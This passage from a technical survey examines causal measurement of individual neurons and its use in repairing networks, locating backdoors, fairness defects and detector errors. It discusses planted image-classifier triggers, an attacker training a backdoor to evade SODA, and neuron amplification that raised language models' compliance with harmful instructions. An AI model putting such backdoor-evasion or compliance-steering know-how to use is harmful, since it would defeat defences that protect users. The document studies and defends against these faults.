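| 2 | +0.406 | +0.480 |
| 6 | +0.482 | +1.780 |

The estimate of +1.780 is impossible because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. The estimate is the same in the extended detector, where the true effect at γ = 6 is −0.515, because z does not affect the derivatives on the four natural samples.

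Even for small changes, the estimate can fail unless the derivative is taken with respect to the neuron's output, after the ReLU, and M varies smoothly. Software usually sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, so differentiating with respect to the weighted sum gives an estimated effect of zero for A and C, and the average becomes −0.023. The share of inputs that a detector flags changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the experimenter has to use the score or the logit instead.

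### Do gradients measure correlation?

Sun and colleagues considered a gradient method for CARE but rejected it because it relies on "statistical correlations", whereas a repair needs causes. I don't think this is right, because the derivative is the limit of (M(y + ε) − M(y))/ε as ε shrinks to zero, with the rest of the layer held fixed. This is the individual causal effect of clamping the neuron at a slightly different value, divided by the change in value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe gradients in the same way.

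In the toy log, with the logit as M, the samples with y1 = 0 have a mean logit of −1 and the one with y1 = 1 has a logit of 0, a difference of 1. Clamping y1 gives an effect of 2. The derivative of the logit with respect to y1 is also 2 on every sample, so here the gradient matches the causal effect rather than the observed difference, even though y1 and y2 are confounded in the data.

The charge may have come from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who make it against methods that fit a simple regression to a network's behaviour. They object to gradients partly because a gradient can be zero in a flat region even though a larger change would matter, which is a real weakness. They also object that a gradient depends on the other inputs. For the function x1·x2 at the point (5, 1000), the derivatives are 1000 for x1 and 5 for x2, yet they regard x2 as the stronger influence. But multiplying each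 derivative by the change that would bring its input to 0 gives −5000 for both, which matches the actual drop in output from 5000 to 0 when either input is set to 0. This second objection therefore applies to the raw derivative, but not to the gradient estimate of a particular clamp.

Gradients are limited because they only describe the effect of small changes to a neuron. A repair can make larger changes, so it is still reasonable for CARE to use clamping instead.

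### Measurements in large models

When the replacement value comes from another input, language-model researchers call the gradient estimate attribution patching. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) writes activation patching with the do-operator and derives attribution patching as its first-order Taylor approximation. Tests of how closely attribution patching matches activation patching are therefore evidence of how well the gradient estimate approximates clamping, though a value from a similar prompt is often closer to the neuron's natural value than a fixed γ would be.

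Gradient estimates can be accurate for individual neurons. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched all 14,336 MLP neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. The gradient estimates' total absolute error was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total absolute effect. The estimates took 0.3 seconds per layer, compared with 53 to 125 seconds for exact patching. A single neuron is a small part of such a layer, so the later layers probably respond almost linearly when it changes.

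Gradient estimates are worse for attention heads, which are larger components than neurons. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Rank correlations with exact patching (Kendall's τ) were between 0.35 and 0.72. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its gradient estimate.

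Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to curvature in the later layers. For a single neuron, the first term that the gradient estimate leaves out is

½·(γ − y)²·∂²M/∂y²

Adding it lowered the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on a task about naming who received something, where the change was too large for the expansion and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

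The correction can also improve individual estimates but make their average worse, as it does for do(y1 = 1) in the toy detector. It reduces A's error from −0.171 to −0.011 and D's from +0.131 to +0.049, and leaves C's unchanged because the second derivative there is zero. The average estimate rises from 0.155 to 0.174, further from the true value of 0.135, because A's error no longer offsets the others.

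Averaging over prompts does not reliably cancel the errors in real models either. Zhang and colleagues found that an attention head's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next. Corrections learned from exact measurements on other prompts reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task, but increased it by 52% in one model on another task.

Accuracy also varies between models, and nobody has fully explained why. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested one plausible cause, layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values on every input, and found that removing it from GPT-2 did not improve the gradient estimates. In the robot-control model π0.5, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the estimated and actual effects (r = 0.089).

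Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, ranked the heads and MLP blocks of small transformers by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights. The rank correlation with the damage from ablation was 0.72 for models that reverse a sequence and 0.27 for models that sort one. This is evidence against using gradient size as a measure of importance. It is weaker evidence against the gradient estimate, which multiplies the derivative with respect to the activation by the size of the change.

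### Whether there is a ranking to recover

Even a perfect approximation cannot give a stable ranking of neurons if their true ranking changes with the inputs. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked single neurons, and groups of about 100 neurons, by their importance for reasoning on each half of a dataset. The correlation between the two halves was only 0.059 for single neurons, but 0.781 for groups. The unstable ranking of single neurons is compatible with the small approximation errors in Gemma, because an estimate can match the intervention's effect on every prompt even when the average effects are too small and variable to rank.

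A stable ranking can also be wrong. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of ranking the rows of a language model's weight matrices. Each row computes one internal number, so setting the row to zero clamps that number to 0. They zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked lowest, then separately the 30% it ranked highest, and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. A good ranking gives a low value in the first test and a high one in the second. For LLaMA-3.1-8B:

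| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 calibration samples | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda (weight size times activation size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8.32 million |

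Integrated gradients average the derivative along a path instead of taking it at one point. Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules. In the audit, both were far better at finding expendable rows than the activation-based methods, though the activation-based rankings were more stable. The audit did not include the plain gradient estimate. It also zeroed thousands of rows together, so it tests whether a ranking finds a good set of rows to zero, not whether each neuron's estimated effect is accurate.

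### Combining gradients with exact clamping

Improving a gradient estimate can take longer than measuring the effect exactly. For one neuron with everything else in its layer held fixed, integrated gradients converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows. On sample C, two points give 0.384, close to the true effect of 0.381. But this method needs separate passes for each neuron, and a single clamped run gives that neuron's exact effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the task of naming who received something, eight-point integrated gradients for 256 neurons took 147 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds. In a separate timing, one second-order correction took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

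It is usually better to rank all the neurons by gradient and then clamp the most promising ones. Zhang and colleagues improve on this by using 64 of their 256 exact measurements per layer on neurons drawn evenly from the whole ranking, and the rest on neurons with the largest estimates. They then add the median error of those 64 to every estimate they have not checked. On Gemma, this reduced the mean absolute error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. Taking the correction from the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings, because their errors are not typical of the rest.

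## Locating the neurons behind bias, backdoors and detection errors

Ranking neurons by average causal effect identifies candidates for the source of a fault. To test them, researchers change the top-ranked neurons and check whether the fault goes away while the rest of the network's behaviour stays the same. A good test also repeats the procedure separately on an equal number of neurons chosen some other way, because a search over enough weights might remove the fault whichever neurons it starts from.

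### CARE: new weights for the top tenth

Sun and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2022 with CARE, on nine networks:

- Three small networks, with 139 to 146 neurons, predict income, credit risk and whether a bank customer will take out a term deposit. Their predictions depend to some extent on age, gender or race.
- Three image classifiers, with 31,610 to 107,595 neurons, contain a planted backdoor. A white 4 × 4 square in the corner of an image makes them choose the attacker's class.
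- Three networks with 305 neurons each advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and each violates a known safety property.

CARE clamps each neuron and averages a fault measure over the samples. For fairness, the measure is the score gap within matched pairs of people, and for backdoors it is the score of the attacker's class. CARE then keeps the 10% of neurons with the most suspicious averages, which leaves 13 neurons in the income network. In the image classifiers, it considers only the dense layers near the output.

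It then looks for better weights for these neurons by particle swarm optimisation. The program keeps 20 candidate sets of weights, each with a velocity. At every step it keeps 80% of a candidate's old velocity and adds two random pulls, one towards the best weights that this candidate has found and one towards the best that any candidate has found. The best weights are those with the lowest value of

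(1 − α) · fault + α · (1 − accuracy)

so a higher α gives more protection to accuracy. The search stops when the property holds, after 10 rounds without improvement, or after 100 rounds. (According to the paper, every candidate starts at the original weights with zero velocity. Both pulls would then be zero and nothing would ever move, so the code presumably scatters the candidates a little.)

The repair reduced the fairness gap, here the difference between groups in the share of favourable predictions, by 61.9% on average, with reductions ranging from 28% to 99%. Sun and colleagues had set a strict limit of 1% on the gap, but three of the six gaps remained above it, at 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.7%.

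In CARE's synthetic samples, gender had no connection with occupation or working hours, so the network could not discriminate through such proxies. On these samples, the income network had a gender gap of 1.3% before repair. Zhang and Sun trained a similar network on the same census data and measured a gap of 24.9% on real records. The networks are not identical, but proxies, which CARE's fairness experiments leave out, probably account for much of the difference.

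For backdoors, the attack's success rate fell from over 98% to under 1%, while accuracy either improved or fell by less than one percentage point. Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender does not know the trigger, so they reconstructed one from the network and used it to measure the success rate. Because the reconstruction does not look quite like the attacker's white square, the result is only indirect evidence that the square itself stopped working.

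On 10,000 inputs that had violated the safety property every time, the repaired aircraft networks violated it at most 0.65% of the time.

### Was it the ranking or the search?

Sun and colleagues repeated the repairs with neurons chosen at random, with neurons chosen by gradient, and with all the weights at once. The averages below come from their results for the individual networks. (For safety, their text gives 36.6% for random neurons and 55.6% for all weights, which does not match those results.)

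| Weights adjusted | Fairness gap removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs (points) | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top neurons by causal ranking | 61.9% | 1.5 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Top neurons by gradient | 73.6% | 17.8 | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| Random neurons | 73.7% | 11.8 | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| All weights | 67.8% | 20.1 | 36.2% | 74.2% |

The ranking clearly mattered for backdoors. The same search hardly weakened the attack when it was given the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The comparison with gradients is less informative, because Sun and colleagues ranked neurons by the raw derivative rather than by the gradient estimate of a clamp's effect.

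Choosing neurons at random reduced the fairness gap more than choosing them by the causal ranking, but it also reduced accuracy much more. With random neurons, the race gap in the income network fell by 99.5% and accuracy fell from 88% to 74%. About three quarters of the people in the census data earn less than the $50,000 threshold, so a network that predicted "below" for everybody would have about the same accuracy and no gap.

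Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. Sun and colleagues picked α separately for each network after seeing how CARE responded to it, then reused those values for the random and gradient selections. For the credit network, they set α to 0.1 for age, which gives accuracy very little weight. A higher α might have let the random selection keep more accuracy at the cost of some fairness. Isolating the ranking's effect would require varying α for each selection and comparing the fairness gains at equal accuracy.

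Sun and colleagues gave the search over all weights the same time as CARE, although it had a far larger space to cover. The comparison shows that localisation saves time, but a longer search might have done as well as CARE.

### Choosing a fairness method from the spread of effects

Zhang and Sun (2022) used the pattern of causal effects to choose among existing fairness methods, without modifying the neurons. These methods alter the training data (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or the finished predictions (post-processing).

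The choice matters because these methods often backfire. Zhang and Sun tried nine of them on ten combinations of network and protected attributes, drawn from four networks. In 18 of the 90 cases, the method made group fairness worse. One post-processing method lowered the accuracy of the network that predicts reoffending by more than 30 points.

Their rule starts from the neurons they count as responsible, whose average unfairness under clamping exceeds the natural unfairness. They apply the same criterion to the input attributes, then proceed as follows:

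1. If at most 10% of the neurons and at most 10% of the attributes are responsible, use post-processing.
2. Otherwise, compute the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the effects of the responsible attributes, and the same for the responsible neurons.
3. If the attributes' effects vary more, use pre-processing. If not, use in-processing.

In the income network, with gender as the protected attribute, 3 attributes (25%) and 33 neurons (26.6%) were responsible. The coefficient was higher for the neurons (0.152) than for the attributes (0.041), so the method under the rule was in-processing. The reasoning is that an uneven distribution gives the repair a clear target.

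The chosen category gave the largest gain in group fairness in 7 of 10 cases, and in all 10 after Zhang and Sun subtracted the loss of accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they designed the rule from experiments on the same four networks they tested it on, and no case reached the post-processing branch. Some of the decisions were also very close, such as the one for gender and race together in the reoffending network, where the coefficients were 0.0018 and 0.0020.

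They also tested individual discrimination, the share of people whose prediction changes when only their protected attributes change. The method selected by the rule was best in 8 of 10 cases after subtracting accuracy loss, and in both failures that method was pre-processing. Only in-processing reduced individual discrimination effectively, so always choosing it would apparently have done better than following the causal analysis.

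A more basic problem is that the definition of responsibility can miss a neuron that carries information about gender to the output. Clamping the neuron fixes it at the same value for everybody, which blocks the information and usually narrows the gap. The neuron's average then falls below the natural unfairness, so the rule doesn't count it as responsible.

The toy detector shows this with the same two groups (A and B against C and D) and 0.6 threshold as before. The natural gap is 0.5.

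| Clamped neuron | Gap at γ = 0 | Gap at γ = 1 | Gap at γ = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| y2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

Neuron y2 is 0 for A and B and positive for C and D. Clamping it to 1 removes the gap, and the detector still flags one member of each group. But both neurons' averages are below 0.5, so neither counts as responsible for the detector's unfairness.

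CARE's fairness ranking has the same weakness, because it also ranks neurons higher when the gap under a clamp is large. Clamping a neuron with no influence leaves the gap at its natural value, which can put that neuron above one that transmits the bias. If some of CARE's top neurons had little influence of any kind, this would help explain why adjusting them lowered accuracy so little and removed less of the gap than adjusting random ones. Nobody has shown that this happened, but listing each selected neuron's effect relative to the natural run would test it.

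### DICE: switching single neurons on and off

*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) presents DICE, a tool that uses both ends of the ranking to report neurons that increase discrimination when active and neurons that reduce it. They tested DICE on ten networks with the same hidden layers as Zhang and Sun's, trained on data about income, reoffending, credit, health, student grades and similar subjects.

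The output measure in DICE is the amount of protected information that reaches the score. For each person, DICE generates every combination of the protected attributes, such as sex, race and age, while leaving everything else unchanged. It runs these variants and groups their scores so that no two scores in a group differ by more than 0.025. With k groups, the measure is log₂ k bits. If 16 variants all get about the same score, there is one group and the measure is 0 bits. With 5 groups it is 2.3 bits, and with 16 it is 4 bits.

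DICE first searches for people against whom the network discriminates heavily. In an hour it generated about 230,000 test cases for the income network, in which the protected attributes supplied 4.05 of a possible 5.3 bits.

It then narrows the search to one layer. For each layer it measures how far the activations move when only the protected attributes change, and it picks the layer where this distance grows most relative to the layers before it. In seven of the ten networks this was the second layer.

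Within that layer, DICE clamps each neuron to two values, one clearly above 0 (on) and one near 0 (off). It takes both from the neuron's statistics, such as its minimum, maximum and mean, and accepts only values that keep the network's accuracy within 5 percentage points of the original. The neuron's effect is the discrimination with it on minus the discrimination with it off, which is the binary formula for the average causal effect.

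DICE lists up to three neurons in each direction and repairs the network by permanently holding one of them on or off. This is the same intervention DICE uses to measure a neuron's effect, and it requires no search for new weights.

In the network that predicts student grades, switching a neuron on instead of off changed the number of groups by as much as 55%. Holding that neuron on cut the average number of groups by 64.3%, from 6.42 to 2.29, and lowered accuracy by 2 points. The reduction is smaller in bits, roughly 55%, because bits are a logarithmic measure.

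This was the best case. If we take the better of the two repairs for each network, the reductions range from 5% to 64%, with a median of about 26%. (Monjezi and colleagues give 6% as the lower end, but by their own figures the heart disease network went from 6.91 groups to 6.59, a reduction of 5%.) The largest loss of accuracy was 4.4 points.

The measured effects predicted the repairs fairly well when the repair held a neuron on. In nine of the ten networks, the effect and the reduction differed by less than 10 percentage points. They did worse when the repair held a neuron off:

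| Network | Increase in discrimination, neuron on instead of off | Reduction when DICE held the neuron off |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| Student grades | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| Bank marketing | 5.7% | 27.4% |
| German credit | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Diabetes | 4.2% | 25.4% |
| Credit default | 3.1% | 17.1% |
| Medical benefits (MEPS16) | 0.6% | 5.9% |

The first column compares two clamps, and the second compares a clamp with the natural run. In the bank network, holding the neuron off removed 27.4% of the groups, and holding it on gives only 5.7 points more discrimination than holding it off. If the test cases are comparable, holding it on would also have removed about 22%. The neuron seems to matter because it varies with the protected attribute, and clamping it to either value stops that variation. An on/off difference misses most of this effect, so repairing a network by clamping also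 requires measuring each clamp against the natural run.

Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their generated people are unrealistic, because changing age or sex alone can produce combinations that don't occur. This probably overstates the discrimination in the original networks, and the percentage reductions may not hold for real applicants.

### SODA: backdoors with natural triggers

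In 2024 Sun and colleagues studied backdoors that have no added pattern, such as the one that makes a network classify green cars as frogs. Given the network and a small set of clean images, their method, SODA, aims to decide whether a backdoor exists, identify the target class (frog) and the victim class (car), and remove the backdoor.

They trained 21 image classifiers on six datasets, 14 with such a backdoor and 7 without. The defender's clean set was 5% the size of the training set.

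SODA applies its offset of 1 to the neurons of the last dense layer and records the effect on the score of every class, separately for the clean images of each class. To find the target class, it then takes these steps:

1. For each class c, list the effects of all the neurons on the score of c.
2. Compute the correlation between this list and the average list for the other classes.
3. Average the correlation over the classes that the images came from.
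4. Flag c if its correlation is abnormally low.

The reasoning is that a backdoor connects the target class to neurons that are normally unrelated to it, such as those that respond to "green" and "wheels". A class counts as abnormal if its outlier score is above 2. This score is the distance of the class's value from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from their median).

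Sun and colleagues trained one network to classify an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The correlation for the digit 3 was 0.45, and those for the other nine digits were between 0.60 and 0.74. Over all ten digits, the median is 0.68 and the median absolute deviation is 0.035. The digit 3 therefore scores 0.23/(1.4826 × 0.035) = 4.4, while the digit 8, which has the next lowest correlation, scores only 1.5.

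To find the victim class, SODA runs clean images of every other class through the network and looks for the class whose images give the target class an unusually high score. An 8 shares part of its shape with a 3, so clean 8s already raise the score for 3.

If the neurons feed the class scores through a linear layer, as the last hidden neurons of a standard ResNet-18 do, adding 1 to a neuron changes the raw score of class c by exactly the weight between them on every image, just as raising y1 by 1 always adds 2 to the toy detector's logit. The causal effect is the absolute value of that weight. We can therefore search for the target class by comparing lists of weights, without using any images.

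SODA identified the correct victim and target in all 14 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 7 clean ones. Neural Cleanse, an established method that looks for unusually small triggers, identified none of the 14 correctly and flagged 3 clean networks.

Leave-one-out estimation measures a neuron's influence by removing it, which is close to clamping it to 0. When Sun and colleagues used it in place of their own effects, they found only 3 of the 14 backdoors. They suspect that the responsible neurons are often inactive on clean images, which is the problem the offset was meant to solve.

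They also used the infected images, which a defender would not have, to check the chosen neurons. SODA's analysis of clean images found 90.3% of the neurons that stood out on infected images but not on clean ones, compared with 63.2% for influence estimation. It also picked out 26.7% of the neurons that stood out only on clean images, compared with 76.4% for influence estimation.

SODA's software may not follow the published rule exactly. In the digit example, the victim class has an outlier score of only 1.6 by the formula above, yet SODA flags it. If the correlations in a clean network were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of classes would fall below the cutoff by chance, so a clean network with 101 classes, like the one trained on Caltech101, would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. Either the real correlations have fewer extreme values than a normal distribution,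 or the code applies some further condition. Before using SODA on a network with many classes, a defender should find out which, preferably by running it on many clean networks.

To remove a backdoor, SODA alters up to 100 clean images of the victim class until the network assigns them to the target class. It then retrains the weights on the paths through the flagged neurons for fewer than five passes over the data, with the altered images given their original labels. The attack's success rate fell from an average of 97.2% to 0% in all 14 networks, and accuracy fell by about 2 points.

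Some of these zeros come from very few images. For the two networks with the green-car backdoor, the changes in success rate under competing methods are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests a test set of about seven green cars. Even if all seven attacks fail, the true success rate could be as high as 35% at 95% confidence.

SODA's success also depends on which layer it analyzes. On two backdoored networks, it also worked on a deep layer just before the last one. On a middle layer it found one of the two backdoors, and on a shallow layer it found neither, after almost ten hours of computing per network. Sun and colleagues think early neurons capture low-level features that influence the decision less directly.

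They also tested an attacker who knows about SODA and trains the network to hide the backdoor from it. SODA missed the backdoor only when the loss term for hiding it was so strong that accuracy fell below 22%. But this attacker evened out the activations of the last layer, while SODA measures the effects of neurons on the class scores. An attacker who trained against the correlations that SODA computes would be a harder test.

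### Detectors of malware and faked speech

In the backdoor experiments, the researchers knew the fault because they had planted it. The causes of a deployed detector's ordinary mistakes are unknown, so it is harder to tell whether an intervention has found the neurons responsible.

In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction-tuned versions of three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, as malware detectors. They tested the models on 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign packages from PyPI, the public repository of Python software. They traced the models' decisions to sets of neurons in the feed-forward layers (the MLP blocks) and divided these neurons into those that help detection and those that inhibit it.

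Amplifying the helpful neurons while suppressing the inhibiting ones could raise accuracy, and doing the reverse pushed the predictions towards a single class. The size and consistency of both effects depended heavily on the model, so a list of neurons from one model is little help in deciding where to look in another. Amplification normally multiplies a neuron's value, which is a soft intervention, and the experiment applied it to a whole set of neurons, so the results don't give the average causal effect of any single neuron at a fixed γ.

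A collapse to one class shows that the neurons influence the decision, but it is weaker evidence that they hold the model's knowledge of malware. With equal numbers of malicious and benign packages, a model that always gives the same answer is right half the time, whether it has lost the ability to tell the two apart or its scores have all shifted in one direction.

The toy detector can produce such a collapse without losing any information. Let C and D be malware and A and B harmless, with a threshold of 0.6:

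| Sample | Natural score | Score under do(y1 = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| B (harmless) | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| C (malware) | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| D (malware) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Accuracy at threshold 0.6 | 75% | 50% |

Under the clamp the detector flags every sample, and accuracy drops to chance. But both malware samples now score higher than both harmless ones, whereas B and C were tied before, so moving the threshold to 0.9 would give perfect accuracy. An experimenter who reports only accuracy would conclude that the clamp destroyed the detector. Reporting how well the scores rank the two classes would help avoid this mistake. One such measure is the probability that a random malware sample outscores a random harmless one, which rises from 0.875 to 1 in the toy case.

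A 2026 audit of two audio deepfake detectors found the same kind of one-sided error without any intervention. The detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST, classify a few seconds of audio as genuine or faked speech. AASIST has about 298,000 parameters, while SSL-AASIST has 318 million because it replaces AASIST's fixed audio filters with a large pretrained speech encoder. On recordings from an unfamiliar collection, AASIST rejected 702 genuine clips and accepted 64 faked ones. SSL-AASIST made 576 errors, all of them rejections of genuine clips.

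Errors like these can arise because the threshold is wrong for the new recordings, the final layer weights its inputs badly, or the earlier layers have lost the relevant information. Both detectors end with 160 neurons that feed two class scores, so the audit proposes training a simple classifier on those 160 values. If this classifier separates genuine from faked speech, the earlier layers have kept the information, and the final layer or the threshold needs fixing. Running this check first could save a debugger from searching thousands of earlier neurons unnecessarily.

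The audit also intervened on the detectors by shifting all the activations of a layer at once. In one layer of AASIST, it took the difference between the average activations for faked and genuine speech. Adding this difference to the activations for genuine clips lowered the probability that the detector assigned to "genuine" from 0.997 to 0.015. Subtracting it from those for faked clips raised that probability from 0.107 to 0.885. Random shifts of the same size did almost nothing, so the effect depends on the direction of the shift and not just its size. This establishes the joint effect of the layer's neurons along one direction, but not which neurons are responsible.

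In the corresponding layer of SSL-AASIST, none of the tested directions changed the decision, even though the two detectors have the same design after the audio front end and were trained on the same labelled recordings. Of nine findings about how these detectors work internally, three held in both models, three reversed, one held only under certain conditions, and two did not apply to SSL-AASIST. For example, some of AASIST's internal values correspond to frequency bands, so one can ask which frequencies it uses as evidence, but the matching values in SSL-AASIST do not correspond to any frequency.

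## Neurons that predict the output and neurons that change it

Researchers often look for the neurons responsible for an outcome without clamping any. They record the neurons' values during natural runs, train a probe (a simple classifier) to predict the outcome from those values, and select the neurons with the largest weights. This covers every neuron in one pass over the data. But a probe conditions on activations rather than setting them, so it can select a neuron that has no effect on the outcome and miss one that has a large effect.

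### How prediction and effect come apart

Two extra neurons in the toy detector show both cases. The first, y3, shares its inputs with y1 and y2 but has no outgoing connections. The second, y4, is 1 on every input and supplies the constant −2:

y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y4 = 1

M = sigmoid(2·y1 + y2 − 2·y4)

All the natural scores are the same as before.

| Neuron | Values on A, B, C, D | Correlation with the score | Effect of clamping to 0 |
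|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0.87 | −0.266 |
| y2 | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.41 | −0.113 |
| y3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| y4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | undefined | +0.296 |

The best predictor is the neuron with no effect, and the neuron with the largest effect predicts nothing because it never varies.

For the logit L, a weighted sum of the neurons, we can write down exactly where a neuron's predictive power comes from:

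Cov(y_k, L) = w_k·Var(y_k) + Σ_{j≠k} w_j·Cov(y_j, y_k)

The weight w_k is the effect on the logit of raising y_k by 1. The first term is the neuron's own contribution, and the sum is the contribution of other neurons that vary with it. For y3 the weight is 0, so its covariance with the logit, 1.875, comes entirely from y1 and y2. For y4 both terms are 0 and would be 0 whatever its weight.

Ample evidence from real networks supports this gap. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports that a neuron's selectivity for one class is only weakly related to the damage from silencing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even if the activations contain none of the information it is meant to detect.

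Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and tense. They then modified the top-ranked neurons to see which ones the model used. The neurons that encoded an attribute only partly overlapped with those the model used for it. The simplest ranking used only the difference between a neuron's average values for, say, singular and plural words. It was not the best ranking for training probes, but it found more of the neurons the model used than two probe-based rankings did.

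*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a similar comparison with sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from a layer's activations. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and by gradient changed a model's true/false answers far more than removing features that ranked high only for the probe. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more, by a relative 0.24 against 0.05. An experimenter who checked the interventions with the probe instead of the model's answers would therefore have picked the group with less effect on those answers.

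### H-Neurons: predicting false answers

Hallucination, in which a language model gives a fluent but false answer, makes a good test case because several groups have studied the same kind of neuron. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict it in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron they computed a contribution score called CETT:

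CETT = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the output of the neuron's layer and h_j is the part that neuron j adds to it. A logistic regression then predicted hallucination from these scores. Its L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. They make up 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand neurons, with about 9 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 160 in Mistral-7B.

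On TriviaQA, classifiers built on H-Neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. The H-Neuron classifiers were also more accurate on a second general dataset and on biomedical questions. The one exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where the H-Neuron classifier scored 43.1% and the random-neuron classifier 50.6%.

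Gao and colleagues call CETT a measure of causal efficacy, but it covers only a neuron's effect on its own layer's output, which later layers may not use. To test for influence on behaviour, they multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading context, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or obeyed a harmful instruction. These rates generally rose as the factor increased, with an average slope of about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, increasing it from 0 to 3 raised these rates by roughly 7 to 9 points on average.

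The neurons therefore predict hallucination, but the intervention changed compliance. Gao and colleagues argue that hallucination is a form of over-compliance, since the model supplies an answer because the user wants one. That is plausible, but the four benchmarks don't show that suppressing H-Neurons makes a model's factual answers more accurate. Gao and colleagues also report a comparison with random neurons for detection but not for the interventions. Scaling 160 arbitrary neurons by three might change compliance too. They conclude that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control.

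Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained the same kind of classifier on five models and six domains, including law, finance and code. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing. It averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. But they count any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment in a financial news sentence or a missed bug in a program, so the poor transfer may mean only that the domains involve different kinds of mistake.

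### Medical models: detection without control

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether neurons that predict wrong medical answers can also correct them. Three medical language models and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each answered about 21,000 questions from four datasets: two of exam questions (MedMCQA and MedQA) and two versions of PubMedQA, which is based on research abstracts. A probe on one layer's activations detected hallucinations with an AUROC between 0.767 and 0.863.

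Carefully chosen neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets smaller than about 50. With 500 random neurons from the layer, detection was almost as good as with the best selection. This fits the H-Neurons result, at least for Llama, where the comparison involved only about nine neurons.

Almost any few hundred neurons will do, perhaps because a probe could score well just by identifying which dataset a question came from. The headline AUROC appears to pool all four datasets, and the models made far more mistakes on the exam questions than on the artificial version of PubMedQA. Meditron-7B, for instance, hallucinated on 74% of MedQA questions and 5% of the artificial ones. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the AUROC of a "detector" that scores each question only by its dataset's hallucination rate.

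| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.719 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.770 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.667 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the activations provide very little information beyond the dataset's name. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested detectors on MedQA alone, the detectors scored only 0.582 and 0.586 for these two models. The score for Llama was 0.785, so its activations carry information about individual answers.

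The source of the question affects both the activations and the chance of a mistake, so it is a shared cause, like the inputs that y3 shares with y1 and y2. A neuron that responds to the format of an exam question would predict errors, but suppressing it would not give the model the medical knowledge it lacks.

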